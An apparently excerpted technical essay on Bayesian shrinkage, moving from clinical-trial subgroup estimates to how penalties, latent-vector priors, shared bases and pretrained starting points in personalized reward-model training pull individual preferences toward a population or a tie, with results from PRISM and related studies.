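Researchers testing a drug often ask whether it works equally well for men and women, or for patients in different regions. Each subgroup has limited data, so statisticians have proposed shrinking its estimated effect toward the effect in the whole trial. Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues simulated how this shrinkage performs when the drug fails in one subgroup (*Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*, 2026).

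Each simulated trial had 1,000 patients and 25 overlapping subgroups. In the relevant scenario, the drug had no effect in a subgroup containing 30% of the patients and reduced the risk of disease progression or death in all the others. The researchers ran the trial 1,000 times and measured effects as the logarithm of the hazard ratio, which compares the rate of progression or death with and without the drug. Zero means no effect, and negative values mean benefit.

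The evaluation covered estimates for two subgroups: the one where the drug really failed and the one that looked worst in each simulated trial. The table shows the shrinkage methods with the least and most bias in the failing subgroup, along with no shrinkage and full pooling. Typical error is the root mean squared error.

| | No shrinkage | Least biased method | Most biased method | Full pooling |
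|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Subgroup where the drug fails** | | | | |
| Typical error | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Bias | 0.00 | −0.09 | −0.24 | −0.39 |
| 95% intervals that contain the truth | 95% | 93% | 73% | 15% |
| **Subgroup that looks worst** | | | | |
| Typical error | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.26 | – |
| Bias | +0.29 | +0.11 | −0.08 | – |
| 95% intervals that contain the truth | 81% | 91% | 89% | – |

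Every shrinkage method did worse than no shrinkage for the subgroup where the drug fails. A bias of −0.24 makes a useless drug appear to reduce the event rate by about 21%. But every shrinkage method did better for the subgroup that looks worst. Without shrinkage, that subgroup was the failing one in only 51% of trials. In the rest, a subgroup where the drug worked looked worst by chance, and its raw estimate greatly understated the drug's benefit. The shrinkage methods identified the failing subgroup in 63% to 67% of trials, because they shrink the noisiest estimates most and so produce fewer false alarms.

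Whether shrinkage helps therefore depends partly on why the researcher became interested in the subgroup. If they chose it because its result was extreme, shrinkage helps protect them from mistaking luck for a real difference. They need this protection less if they already had a good reason to expect a difference, such as a biological marker connected to the drug's mechanism, so Wolbers and colleagues let researchers exempt such a subgroup from shrinkage.

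In a real trial it can be hard to know which situation applies. The GALLIUM trial compared two treatments for follicular lymphoma, a blood cancer, and found an overall hazard ratio of 0.66 in favour of the newer one. Among low-risk patients the ratio was 1.17, which suggests harm, but this was based on only 40 events and the 95% interval ran from 0.63 to 2.19. Wolbers and colleagues obtained shrunken estimates between 0.68 and 0.89, all suggesting benefit. *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (Wolbers, Vázquez Rabuñal and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the same trial, notes that nobody had a clinical reason in advance to expect a different effect in low-risk patients. That favours the shrunken estimates, though 40 events cannot rule out that the treatment is less effective in these patients.

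### Checking that the estimates add up

George and colleagues draw a general test from the hospital case. Even when individual estimates can't be checked, their total must match what is known about the group. To apply the test, a researcher chooses a group in advance, adds up the model's predictions for its members, and compares the total with outcomes the model has not seen.

The same idea shows how large a group has to be before the test can detect a problem. If its N members are a random sample of the population that the model describes, the average of their own averages varies around μ with variance (τ² + V)/N. It should therefore fall within about 2√((τ² + V)/N) of the target 95% of the time. With the earlier values and five ratings each, τ² + V is 200:

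| Members of the group | Expected range around the target |
|---|---|
| 1 | ±28 points |
| 10 | ±8.9 points |
| 100 | ±2.8 points |
| 1,000 | ±0.9 points |

The test protects the smallest groups least. One rater who averages 80 is no evidence against a target of 60, but the average of a thousand raters who together average 80 is about 45 standard deviations from what the model implies. With only ten raters, the test would usually miss a difference even if they all lie 8 points from the target.

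A model can also pass for one group and fail for another. George and colleagues also compared the ten hospitals that *US News and World Report* ranked highest for heart care with matched patients elsewhere, and mortality was about 2 points lower at the ranked hospitals. All the models predicted lower mortality there, including the single-target model that had failed badly for small hospitals. A model that passes for a group can still be wrong about its unusual members. The volume-based target, for example, gives the right total for small hospitals but overstates mortality at the good ones.

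The developer has to choose the group in advance, because the most extreme of 25 subgroups will often fail the test by luck. The test also requires a record of who gave each judgment and which raters belong to the group. Hospitals have a known volume, but a developer would first have to find a characteristic that predicts raters' preferences as well as volume predicts mortality, and demographic labels may not be good enough.

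## Which parts of reward-model training act as a prior?

The statisticians who argued about hospital death rates could see the shrinkage target and dispute it, but developers of reward models seldom write one down. Even so, the penalties used in training, the limits on what the model can represent, and the model that training starts from favour some preferences over others before a person's own data are considered.

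A training method pulls a reward model toward the point where the method's penalty is zero, or toward the model's state before it has any data on a person. The effect on preferences depends on what the model predicts there. If it predicts a typical rater's choices, the method pulls predictions for unusual people toward those choices. If it gives every answer an equal chance, the method makes all preferences look weaker without favoring the majority's. If moving there changes no predicted choice, the method is not a prior on preferences.

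Centering rewards near zero, for example, is not a prior on preferences, because subtracting the same number from every answer's reward leaves the margins unchanged. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, shows that this still holds when the number differs between users. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which scores a software agent's attempts at a task, re-centres its scores after every fitting step because only their relative values matter later. It also penalizes the squared scores, which does have an effect. For two answers with rewards r₁ and r₂,

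r₁² + r₂² = ½(r₁ + r₂)² + ½(r₁ − r₂)².

A penalty on the sum r₁ + r₂ only centers the rewards, but a penalty on r₁² + r₂² also shrinks every margin r₁ − r₂ toward zero, which is a tie, because the sum of squares includes the squared margin.

| Part of training | What it shrinks | Toward what | What it cannot express, or learns last |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward for everyone | Each person's margins | The margin that best fits the pooled votes | Any disagreement between people |
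| Penalty on departures from shared weights | Each person's difference from the shared reward | The shared reward | Reversals of a common preference |
| KL penalty on a vector that represents the user | The vector | A distribution common to all users | Any difference between users, if the vector collapses |
| A small shared set of basis rewards | The part of a preference outside the set | What the basis rewards predict | Preferences that too few users reveal |
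| A pretrained starting model | Changes made during training | The starting model's own leanings | Preferences that few comparisons bear on |
| Penalty on uncertain rewards | Margins or scores with little data behind them | A tie, or a low score | Preferences for rarely rated answers |

### One reward for everyone

Using a single reward for everyone is full pooling, which sets ω to 0 for each individual. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, describe one user who prefers a formal answer and another who prefers a casual one. A model with a single reward scores the two answers about equally and satisfies neither user.

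When the two sides are unequal, the pooled margin favours the larger one but understates how strongly people feel. Suppose 90% of raters favour answer A by a margin of 4 and the other 10% favour answer B by the same amount. The average margin is 3.2, but A wins only 89% of the votes, so the pooled margin that best fits them is 2.0. The model cannot represent firm disagreement, so the minority's votes reduce the margin as if every rater were less sure.

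Dong and colleagues measured how often the majority's choice matches each user's own, and found rates from 33% to 93% among the eight simulated users in the PersonalLLM dataset. A reward model that learned the majority's choices perfectly would therefore be wrong about two-thirds of the most unusual user's choices. More data from that user would hardly help, because it would shift the pooled reward only slightly.

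### A penalty on departures from shared weights

A developer can instead give each user a personal reward and penalize its distance from a shared one. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, do this openly. An existing reward model converts each answer into 4,096 numbers, and their method learns a few directions in that space along which rewards can vary. A user's weights on these directions are

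user's weights = shared weights + user's departure.

The training loss penalizes the squared change in reward that each user's departure from the population causes. When the departure is zero, the penalty is zero and the user gets the population's reward, so the penalty shrinks each user's reward toward that of a typical person.

A squared penalty has the same effect as a normal prior. If the loss is summed over comparisons, adding (departure)²/(2τ²) gives the most probable estimate under a normal prior with variance τ², so a heavier penalty corresponds to a smaller τ². Eldagla and colleagues instead average the loss over comparisons. With a penalty weight of λ and an average of n̄ comparisons per user, the implied τ² is then 1/(2λn̄). If every user supplied twice as many comparisons and the developer kept λ the same, the estimates would be shrunk just as much as before. Eldagla and colleagues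 avoid this problem by choosing λ on held-out data.

In other models the prior is explicit, as it is in Raj's for each rater's slope and offset. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (Li, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) gives each person a ranking that varies around a shared one, and a single parameter sets how closely the two are correlated. These rankings can leave two items unordered, so a person may have no preference between them. The simplest form of the model is a hierarchical version of Plackett–Luce, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer rankings.

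### How long a reversed preference takes to learn

A prior centred on the population average delays the learning of some preferences much more than others. Suppose people in general favour answer A by a margin of 1, while one group favours answer B by the same margin, so the group's true margin is −1. The prior for the group's margin is normal, with mean +1 and variance τ².

At a margin of −1, the group's members choose A 27% of the time. Each comparison then carries 0.27 × 0.73, or about 0.197, units of statistical information. The usual normal approximation gives the group's own estimate a sampling variance of

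V = 1/(0.197n) ≈ 5.1/n

after n comparisons. The expected shrunken estimate is

ω × (−1) + (1 − ω) × (+1) = 1 − 2ω.

It is negative, and so favours the right answer, only when ω is above one half. This requires V to be smaller than τ², so n must exceed about 5.1/τ². Even then, the estimate from a particular sample may have the wrong sign, so the last column of the table shows how many comparisons are needed for the sign to be right 90% of the time.

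| Prior variance (τ²) | Comparisons before the expected estimate favours B | Comparisons before 90% of estimates favour B |
|---|---|---|
| No shrinkage | 1 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 51 | 76 |

The normal approximation is rough for so few comparisons. Under the exact Bradley–Terry likelihood, if A gets its expected 27% of choices, the most probable margin changes sign slightly sooner, after about 9 comparisons for τ² = 0.5 and 43 for τ² = 0.1.

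Overturning the prior takes more comparisons when the majority's preference is strong or the minority's is mild. If the population's margin is 3 instead of 1, the numbers in the middle column rise from 10 and 51 to 31 and 153. If the population's margin stays at 1 but the group's is only −0.5, they are 17 and 85. These comparisons must also be relevant to the disagreement in question. PRISM's records are short and spread over many topics, so they could seldom have overturned a tight prior on any one issue. Unless the model knows who belongs to the group, it needs this many comparisons from each member.

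The delay comes from where the prior is centred. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings et al., 2025) also uses a squared penalty, but applies it to the user's whole weight vector instead of its difference from a shared vector. This centres the prior on zero, where every answer gets a reward of zero and both answers in a comparison are equally likely to be chosen. The expected estimate in the example is then −ω, which favours B from the first comparison. But the model also can't predict a new user's preferences, even on questions where nearly everyone agrees, so it loses the main benefit of using other people's data.

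### A latent vector that collapses

Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, represents each user by a latent vector, a list of numbers that the model infers from the user's choices. A network called the encoder reads some of the user's comparisons and returns a normal distribution for the vector, with a mean and a variance for each coordinate. A second network, the decoder, takes a prompt, an answer and a vector drawn from that distribution, and returns a reward. Training maximizes

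log-probability of the user's choices − β × (KL divergence of the user's distribution from the prior).

The prior is a standard normal distribution, the same for everyone. For each coordinate with mean m and variance s², the divergence is

½(m² + s² − ln s² − 1).

The penalty is zero when m is 0 and s² is 1. Moving a user's mean two units from zero in one coordinate adds 2β to the loss, so training will keep it there only if that improves the predictions enough. The decoder learns from user vectors centred on zero, so a vector near zero represents a typical user.

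The collapse happens when the decoder stops using the vector. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) suggests two possible reasons. Preferences over long texts are noisy and hard to compress, so the encoder's early output is unreliable. The decoder also receives the full prompt and answer, which are enough to predict what most people would choose. Once the decoder stops using the vector, changing the vector no longer improves predictions, so only the penalty still acts on the encoder. Even a tiny β then pushes every user's distribution onto the prior. Kim and Kim observed this during training. The means and variances carried some information at first, but then the means drifted to 0 and the variances to 1.

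They tested VPL on simulated users of four types, who valued helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following or truthfulness. They counted a coordinate as active if its mean varied noticeably across the test data. With two sizes of language model and three values of β, from 0.0000003 to 0.00003, no coordinate was active in any of the settings. Accuracy was also about the same as with a single reward for everyone:

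| Language model | Single reward | VPL | Kim and Kim's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% |
| 8 billion parameters | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

The last column shows that the data did contain information about individual users, since a method designed to prevent collapse found some. The method trains the encoder to give opposite vectors to a user and to an imaginary user who makes the opposite choices. The same swap is also a test. If reversing all of a user's choices doesn't change the vector, the vector contains no information about what that user prefers.

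Lowering β does not reliably prevent collapse. With only two types of user, VPL collapsed at the smallest β but kept about 90% of its coordinates active at the middle one. Even with those coordinates active, it was only about 0.1 points more accurate than the single reward. VPL did work on a much simpler task with one prompt and two types of pet lover, reaching 99.7% accuracy with the smaller language model but only 75.3% with the larger one.

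*VISTA* (2026), which infers users' values from a few survey answers, also treats collapse, in which the decoder learns to predict population-level choices, as a known limitation of VPL. Lee and colleagues found VPL less accurate than a single reward on all three of their datasets, including PRISM, where VPL scored 59.2% and the single reward scored 60.1%. Collapse alone should only reduce VPL's accuracy to that of the single reward, so VPL probably had other problems.

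Lee and colleagues use a different prior in their own method, with several centres learned from the population. This prior doesn't penalize a user for being far from the average if other users have similar preferences, but it still fully penalizes someone whose preferences match none of the centres. When Lee and colleagues replaced it with a standard normal prior, accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.7% on the PersonalLLM users with the most diverse preferences and from 61.8% to 60.2% on PRISM.

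### A small shared basis

Many personalization methods assume that everyone's reward is a mixture of a few basis rewards. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) learns the basis from all users together and gives each user nonnegative weights that sum to one. For a new user, it keeps the basis fixed and fits only the weights, which takes little data.

These restrictions limit which preferences the model can represent. On any pair of answers, the margin it assigns to a user is a weighted average of the basis margins, so it lies between the smallest and the largest of them. If every basis reward favours A, no choice of weights can describe a person who favours B, however many comparisons that person supplies.

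Eldagla and colleagues demonstrated this with 60 simulated users who often had opposite preferences. With one basis reward, LoRe's accuracy was 51%, close to guessing, because it had to rank the answers in the same order for every user. Their own method, which allows negative weights, reached 89% with one basis reward. LoRe also reached 89% with a second basis reward, which could represent the opposite preference.

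Negative weights cannot represent a preference that the basis omits. If a user wants answers to cite their sources and no basis reward depends on citations, two answers that differ only in their citations get the same reward. The user's comparisons cannot change this while the basis is fixed.

Whether a basis includes a preference depends partly on how many people hold it. Shenfeld and colleagues begin with singular value decomposition, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a table of users' choices, and then refine these patterns by fitting them directly to the choices. Suppose 500 users have an unusual taste that shifts their choice probabilities by 0.1, while 10 users have a different taste that shifts theirs by 0.5. For each comparison, the first taste contributes 500 × 0.1², or 5, to the total squared variation, and the second contributes 10 × 0.5², or 2.5.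 If the basis has room for only one, it includes the larger group's milder taste.

Kang proves a more general condition for when a shared basis can be learned well. Users' weight vectors must together span every direction of reward that could change which answer is best for someone. If the model's basis contains an error g, the reward of a user with true weights λ changes by λ·g. If λ·g is zero for all users, nobody's choices can reveal the error. When the condition holds, along with some regularity assumptions, a learner that acts only on its current best estimate loses a bounded total amount of reward to mistakes, however long it runs. When the condition fails, the total reward lost by any learner in a broad class can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions.

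This condition is about whether a direction can be learned at all, and a very small group can satisfy it. But if only one user in a thousand reveals a direction, the average of (λ·g)² is a thousandth of what it would be if everyone did, so learning could take far longer. Kang also assumes a fixed set of users, so the result gives no guarantee for a newcomer whose preference nobody revealed while the basis was being learned.

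Some developers choose the basis themselves. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) start with 16 to 29 predefined rewards, depending on the task, and use a person's comparisons to decide how to blend models trained on each one. The expected weights under their prior are equal, so a person who gives no feedback gets an equal blend. Nobody estimated that blend from a population, so it may not match a typical person's preferences. The weights cannot be negative, so the method cannot represent a preference for less of anything the rewards measure.

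Shen and colleagues also show that more comparisons don't necessarily overcome the prior, because a comparison is informative only about the ways in which its two answers differ. If a person never sees two answers that differ in length, even a thousand comparisons provide no direct evidence of how much that person values brevity, so the weight on brevity depends on the prior. In their experiments with simulated users, dropping the prior made the estimated weights vary more from sample to sample, but the resulting models often produced answers the users liked better.

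### The pretrained starting point

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model already trained on a vast amount of text. Preference training then changes that model only as far as the comparisons push it. The starting model therefore acts as a prior, even if the training loss contains no penalty for moving away from it.

A simple approximation shows which preferences change last. Suppose the loss is quadratic, with curvature h in some direction. After t steps of gradient descent with step size η, training has covered a share of

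1 − (1 − ηh)^t

of the distance from the starting value to the value that best fits the data. This share plays the role of ω. The curvature is larger when more of the comparisons bear on that direction. If ηh is 0.01 for a common issue, 300 steps cover 95% of the distance. For an issue that comes up a twentieth as often, the same 300 steps cover only 14%.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measured this effect in ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about agency, such as "freedom" and "success", and models built on Gemma to words about communion, such as "love" and "friends".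 The underlying language models showed the same difference before any preference training.

The researchers trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early in training, then levelled off about a third of the way through without closing. In runs with different amounts of data, removing most of the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. Christian and colleagues note that concurrent work by Murthy and colleagues also found differences between starting models that narrowed during training but didn't disappear.

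An explicit penalty may make the starting point matter even more. Christian and colleagues examined two reward models that other developers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, with a regularizer that preserves the starting model's ability to generate text. The gap between Llama and Gemma was still large. The regularizer is a plausible cause, but these models also differed from the others in their training data. LoRe has a similar optional penalty. According to Eldagla and colleagues, raising its weight draws the basis toward the reward direction of an existing reward model.

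Unlike the others, this prior is centred on the starting model's values rather than an average of the raters'. Llama and Gemma lean in different directions, so they can't both match the typical rater in the same dataset. The pull may help a minority whose values resemble the starting model's and hurt a majority whose values differ. Christian and colleagues tested mainly one-word answers and two broad kinds of value, and did not compare groups of raters. But if overcoming a general leaning takes 100,000 comparisons, a preference that appears in only a few hundred of them may hardly change the model.

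### Penalties on uncertain rewards

A developer may also want the reward model to be cautious where it has little data. Lee and colleagues do this by shrinking uncertain margins. Each basis reward gives its own margin for a pair of answers, and the user's weights determine the mean and the variance of these margins. In place of the mean, the training loss uses

mean / √(1 + π × variance / 8).

Suppose a user puts equal weight on two basis rewards, one with a margin of +4 and the other with −2. The mean is 1 and the variance is 9, so the adjusted margin is 0.47, and the predicted chance that the user chooses the first answer falls from 73% to 62%. If the user had put all the weight on one basis reward, the variance would be zero and the adjustment would leave the margin unchanged.

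This method shrinks toward indifference and doesn't directly favour the majority, because dividing a margin by a positive number cannot change its sign. Removing it lowered average accuracy on PRISM from 61.8% to 58.2%. But it could still disadvantage unusual users during training, because comparisons with a high variance have less influence on what the model learns. A user about equally far from every preference in the basis gets spread-out weights and often a high variance, so their comparisons may do little to move the basis toward their preferences. Lee and colleagues report higher accuracy than competing methods even for the users whose preferences were most uncertain, but they don't separate users with rare preferences from users with inconsistent ones.

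A cruder method is to subtract a multiple of the uncertainty from the reward. Developers often estimate the uncertainty by training several reward models and measuring how much they disagree. The subtraction is meant to stop the language model from exploiting answers that score well only by mistake, but it can also reverse a correct ranking. Suppose a familiar type of answer has an estimated reward of 1.0 with an uncertainty of 0.2, while a rarely rated type has 1.5 with an uncertainty of 1.0. Subtracting the uncertainty leaves 0.8 for the familiar answer and 0.5 for the rare one. The answer preferred by a group with rare tastes is then ranked lower, even if the estimate of 1.5 was right. This method assumes that an unfamiliar answer is probably worse than its estimated reward, rather than pulling the estimate toward a typical person's preferences or toward indifference.

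Shenfeld and colleagues use uncertainty to choose each question, asking the user to compare the two answers for which their preference is hardest to predict from the responses so far. 10 to 20 such questions are enough to estimate the user's weights on the basis rewards. Uncertainty about an answer therefore leads to more data instead of a lower score, though the questions can reveal only preferences that the basis can represent.

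## What happens when real rater data are shrunk?

PRISM links every rating to the person who gave it, so researchers can shrink the estimates for each rater and check them against held-out ratings. Two studies from 2026 did this. Raj shrank estimates of how each rater uses the rating scale and predicted scores clearly better than with one rule for everyone. Eldagla and colleagues shrank estimates of what each rater prefers and found that these added nothing to a shared estimate. The results are compatible because how generously people rate is different from which answers they prefer.

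### Shrinking how raters use the scale

As described earlier, Raj's method, PEBS, leaves the reward model unchanged and shrinks the slope and offset of each rater's line toward the population values:

predicted score = slope × reward + offset

It first fits the lines by least squares. A slope's sampling variance V is σ² / (n × the variance of the rewards), so a slope is imprecise if the rater gave few ratings or saw answers with similar rewards.

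Raj trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 26,876 PRISM comparisons and fitted lines for the 1,394 participants with at least six ratings. To test the lines, he divided each person's ratings into five parts and predicted each part from the other four. The errors are root mean squared errors in points.

| Method | Error | Change from one shared line |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model without a fitted line | 27.13 | +6.3% |
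| One line for everyone (full pooling) | 25.52 | – |
| A separate line for each rater (no pooling) | 23.73 | −7.0% |
| Shrunk lines (partial pooling) | 23.33 | −8.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from fitting a separate line to each rater. Shrinking the lines removes another 0.40 points of error, or 1.7%. This gain is small because most raters supplied enough ratings to estimate an offset well. Raj estimates the between-rater variance of the offsets at 115.7 and the standard deviation of a single rating at 23.5. For a rater with 46 ratings, V is therefore about 12 and ω is 0.91, while ω drops to 0.56 for a rater with six.

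Used alone, shrunken offsets reduce the error by 7.46% and shrunken slopes reduce it by 0.74%. The gain from offsets appeared even when Raj shuffled the rewards at random, so it reflects how generously people rate rather than what they like.

The improvement is smaller in tests stricter than a random split, which puts ratings from the same conversation in both the training and test data. It falls to 7.55% when PEBS predicts later ratings from earlier ones, and to 5.88% when it predicts the ratings in a conversation left entirely out of the training data. On the last test, a competing method that groups raters around learned prototypes achieved 8.13%.

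Separate lines needed about 20 ratings per person to match the shared line. Shrunk lines beat the shared line with five or more ratings per person but did worse with about three. Raj attributes the worse result to the tradeoff between bias and variance, but poor estimates of the variances seem a likelier cause, because shrinkage with the correct variances never does worse on average than full pooling. Raj advises developers to use the shared line until a rater has given five ratings.

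### Who loses under PEBS

PEBS lowered the error for 1,002 raters (71.9%) and raised it for 392 (28.1%). Raj presents the higher errors as a drawback of shrinkage for people who really are extreme. He also warns that PEBS shrinks raters with few ratings the most, which could understate underrepresented groups if their members supply less data. He recommends a check on minority raters when they matter to a decision.

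The warning is reasonable, but the split is not evidence for it. Raj's baseline is the single shared line, which gives every rater an ω of zero and is therefore the heaviest shrinkage possible. The 392 raters did worse because PEBS moved their estimates away from the average, and the people most at risk from that are ordinary ones. Consider the offset alone, for a rater whose true offset is a distance d from the average. The shared line has a squared error of d², and PEBS has a higher expected error only if

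d² < τ²V/(τ² + 2V).

With 46 ratings, the limit is about 3.2 points.

We have to compare the shrunk lines with the separate ones to see whom shrinkage hurts. Here the shrunk lines did better for 77.3% of raters. Under the break-even rule, we expect shrinkage to hurt raters who are far from the average.

| Shrunk lines compared with | Did better | Did worse | Raters expected to lose, given 46 ratings | Their share of a normal population |
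|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared line | 71.9% | 28.1% | Within 3.2 points of the average | 23% |
| Separate lines | 77.3% | 22.7% | More than 15.6 points from the average | 15% |

The last two columns ignore slopes and assume that everyone gave 46 ratings. Chance also affects the observed shares, because each person has only a few dozen test ratings and the lines often differ little. Raj plots each rater's improvement against the number of ratings, not against how unusual the rater is, so we can't tell from his results whether the 22.7% are unusual or just unlucky.

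### What PEBS cannot change

Raj proves that PEBS leaves every ranking unchanged as long as the slopes are positive. If the slope is positive, then

slope × r₁ + offset > slope × r₂ + offset

exactly when r₁ > r₂. The measured accuracy at predicting which of two answers a rater prefers was 68.34% both with the shared line and with the shrunk ones. Only one of the 1,394 raters had a negative slope after shrinkage, which would reverse that person's rankings.

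PEBS can learn that someone rates harshly, but not that they prefer short answers when the reward model scores long ones higher. It can still change how confident a prediction is. The average Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs fell by 5.7%, though the loss on a typical pair hardly changed. Raj attributes the drop to a minority of raters with unusual offsets. But an offset cancels when we subtract one of a rater's scores from another, so the slopes are a likelier source.

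His main theorem concerns the cost of having to estimate τ². Let R be the average squared error of the shrunken slopes, R* the error with the true τ², and J the number of raters. Then

R ≤ (1 + c/J) × R* + a remainder that shrinks exponentially as J grows,

where c is at most (64/3)(1 + M)² and M is the largest value of V/τ² for any rater. M is about 4 in PRISM, so c could be as high as 533, and the first term allows an error 38% above the ideal. In Raj's simulations of PRISM, the actual excess was about 0.2%. It is so small because R is lowest at the true τ², where the curve is flat, so a modest mistake in τ² hardly matters. The theorem assumes normally distributed slopes, a known μ and a separate set of raters for estimating τ². Like Stein's result, it limits the average error and promises nothing to any one person.

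Raj also gives a formula for predicting the benefit from a small pilot study. For each rater, the expected reduction in squared error compared with the shared line is

τ² × ω for the offset + τ² × ω × (variance of the rewards) for the slope,

with the τ² and ω that belong to each. Full pooling leaves an error of τ², and shrinkage removes a share ω of it. The formula predicted a gain of 8.43% on PRISM, where the observed gain was 8.58%. It was also within 0.2 percentage points on harm ratings from *PluriHarms* (2026), in which 100 people judged 150 prompts. On MultiPref, where raters use a five-point scale, it predicted 17.96% and the observed gain was 0.47%. A developer should therefore not rely on it when ratings fall into a few categories.

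### Failures on other base models

PEBS sometimes made predictions much worse in tests with other language models, but those tests used scoring attributes in place of human raters. The dataset, HelpSteer2, does not identify its raters, so Raj treated five attributes, such as coherence and verbosity, as if each were a rater, then trained several models to predict coherence. PEBS reduced the error by 42% with Phi-3, but increased it by 171% with Llama-3-8B and by 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. A 20% reduction with Mistral-Small was too uncertain to count as a gain.

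The two models that failed had learned to give nearly every answer the same score. A line fitted to rewards that barely vary has an unreliable slope, and five raters are too few to estimate τ² well. When Raj trained the models on verbosity instead, PEBS improved the coherence predictions with all four models but made the verbosity predictions worse. The problem seems to depend on what the reward model was trained to predict, although Raj does not claim to have shown why. With human raters, PEBS lowered the error on both PRISM and PluriHarms for all three reward models he tried, including one built on Llama.

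### Do demographics explain the differences?

The revised hospital model shrank hospitals toward the average of those with similar volume. Doing the same for raters requires a characteristic that predicts how people rate. Raj tested age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English. After correction for multiple tests, only gender was related to raters' offsets, and it explained 1.8% of their variance. None of the six was related to the slopes. Separate targets for men and women would lower the between-rater variance of the offsets only from about 116 to 114, so the estimates would hardly change.

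Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, reached a similar conclusion about ratings of text. They trained Llama 3 on 147,297 judgments by 2,614 people of how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. Including a rater's age, gender, race and education in the input improved predictions for raters in the training data. Including an ID number improved them much more, and adding demographics to the ID made little further difference. Demographics did not improve predictions for new raters. Among raters in the training data, demographics helped most for people with a unique combination of characteristics, which suggests that the model had used the combination to identify individuals.

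Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found that using demographics and experience with language models made predictions of PRISM rankings 0.55 percentage points worse. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found that differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variance in labels for sexism. Demographics and unexplained error together accounted for the other 8%.

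However, in *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), demographic information improved predictions of individual ratings by about 10%. The subject of the text may explain some of the disagreement between studies. Orlikowski and colleagues note that demographic effects seem strongest when a text concerns the rater's own group, as when LGBTQ raters judge homophobic comments. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, also finds that the effects depend on the task and cautions against inferring an individual's judgments from group membership. Demographics could therefore explain little of the variance across PRISM and still matter for a few topics.

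### Shrinking what raters prefer

Reward Basis Decomposition, the method of Eldagla and colleagues, can change rankings. As described earlier, it builds each user's reward from a few learned directions, with weights that are the sum of a shared part and the user's own departure. Write V for the directions, w̄ for the shared weights, δᵤ for user u's departure and Δ for the difference between the chosen and rejected answers' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them. The training loss is

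−average of log σ(Δ · V(w̄ + δᵤ)) + λ_pop × ‖Vw̄‖² + λ_δ × average of ‖Vδᵤ‖²,

where σ is here the logistic function. The first term rewards correct predictions of users' choices, and the last one shrinks each user toward the shared reward. To measure what the departures contribute, the researchers fitted the whole model, set every δᵤ to zero and compared accuracy on held-out comparisons.

The data came from PRISM and Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from about 15,000 people in five countries. The Community Alignment sample was 200 users with English-language data and a median of 225 comparisons each. The departures changed accuracy for these users by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, or less than a tenth of a percentage point. On PRISM, with 1,029 users and far fewer comparisons each, a reward fitted to one user predicted that user's choices about as well as a reward fitted to a different user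 chosen at random.

The shared part learned from the raters. In one set of runs, its accuracy was 63.3% on PRISM, compared with 59.0% for an existing reward model, and 70.5% on Community Alignment, compared with 63.6%.

A penalty that is too strong could produce the same null result by holding every departure near zero. Eldagla and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on Community Alignment with nine penalty weights, including zero. Without the penalty, the departures contributed −0.0012 ± 0.0024. Stopping training once performance on validation data levelled off may still have kept the departures small. The researchers also found no gain for users with more data, whether the 141 with at least 200 comparisons or the 37 with at least 250.

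They also fitted departures for 60 new users while keeping the shared reward and the directions fixed:

| Comparisons from each new user | Accuracy with the shared reward | Accuracy with a departure | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

### Can the method detect individual preferences?

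To check whether the method could have missed real differences, Eldagla and colleagues tested it on the 60 simulated users described earlier, who had been given different preferences. The users did not all prefer the same answer in 37% of the distinct pairs. On one split of the data, a single reward for everyone predicted 52% of choices, while users' own fitted rewards predicted 91%. But for only about half of the users, the method's estimate was closer to their own true preferences than to someone else's.

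A second test used PRISM's real answers. The researchers removed any existing preference along one direction, then planted opposite preferences along it in two groups of users. With 15 comparisons per user, accuracy was 54% without the planted preferences and 83% with them. PRISM's short user records can therefore reveal a strong, simple disagreement. But the planted signal was large, at half the typical distance between two answers' embeddings, and the researchers did not test weaker preferences or ones that only a few users hold.

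### Why LoRe's earlier gains were larger

Bose and colleagues had reported much better results from personalization. On PRISM, their method LoRe reached 71.0%, compared with 62.5% for one shared reward, with fewer than four training examples per user. But a bug in the released code affected those figures. The code passed chosen answers to the model as plain text but rejected answers as a programming list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could pick the chosen answer from the punctuation alone. When Eldagla and colleagues corrected the formatting, LoRe's accuracy in their replication fell from about 98% to 59%, roughly the same as the existing reward model it started from. They say the LoRe team confirmed the problem in private correspondence.

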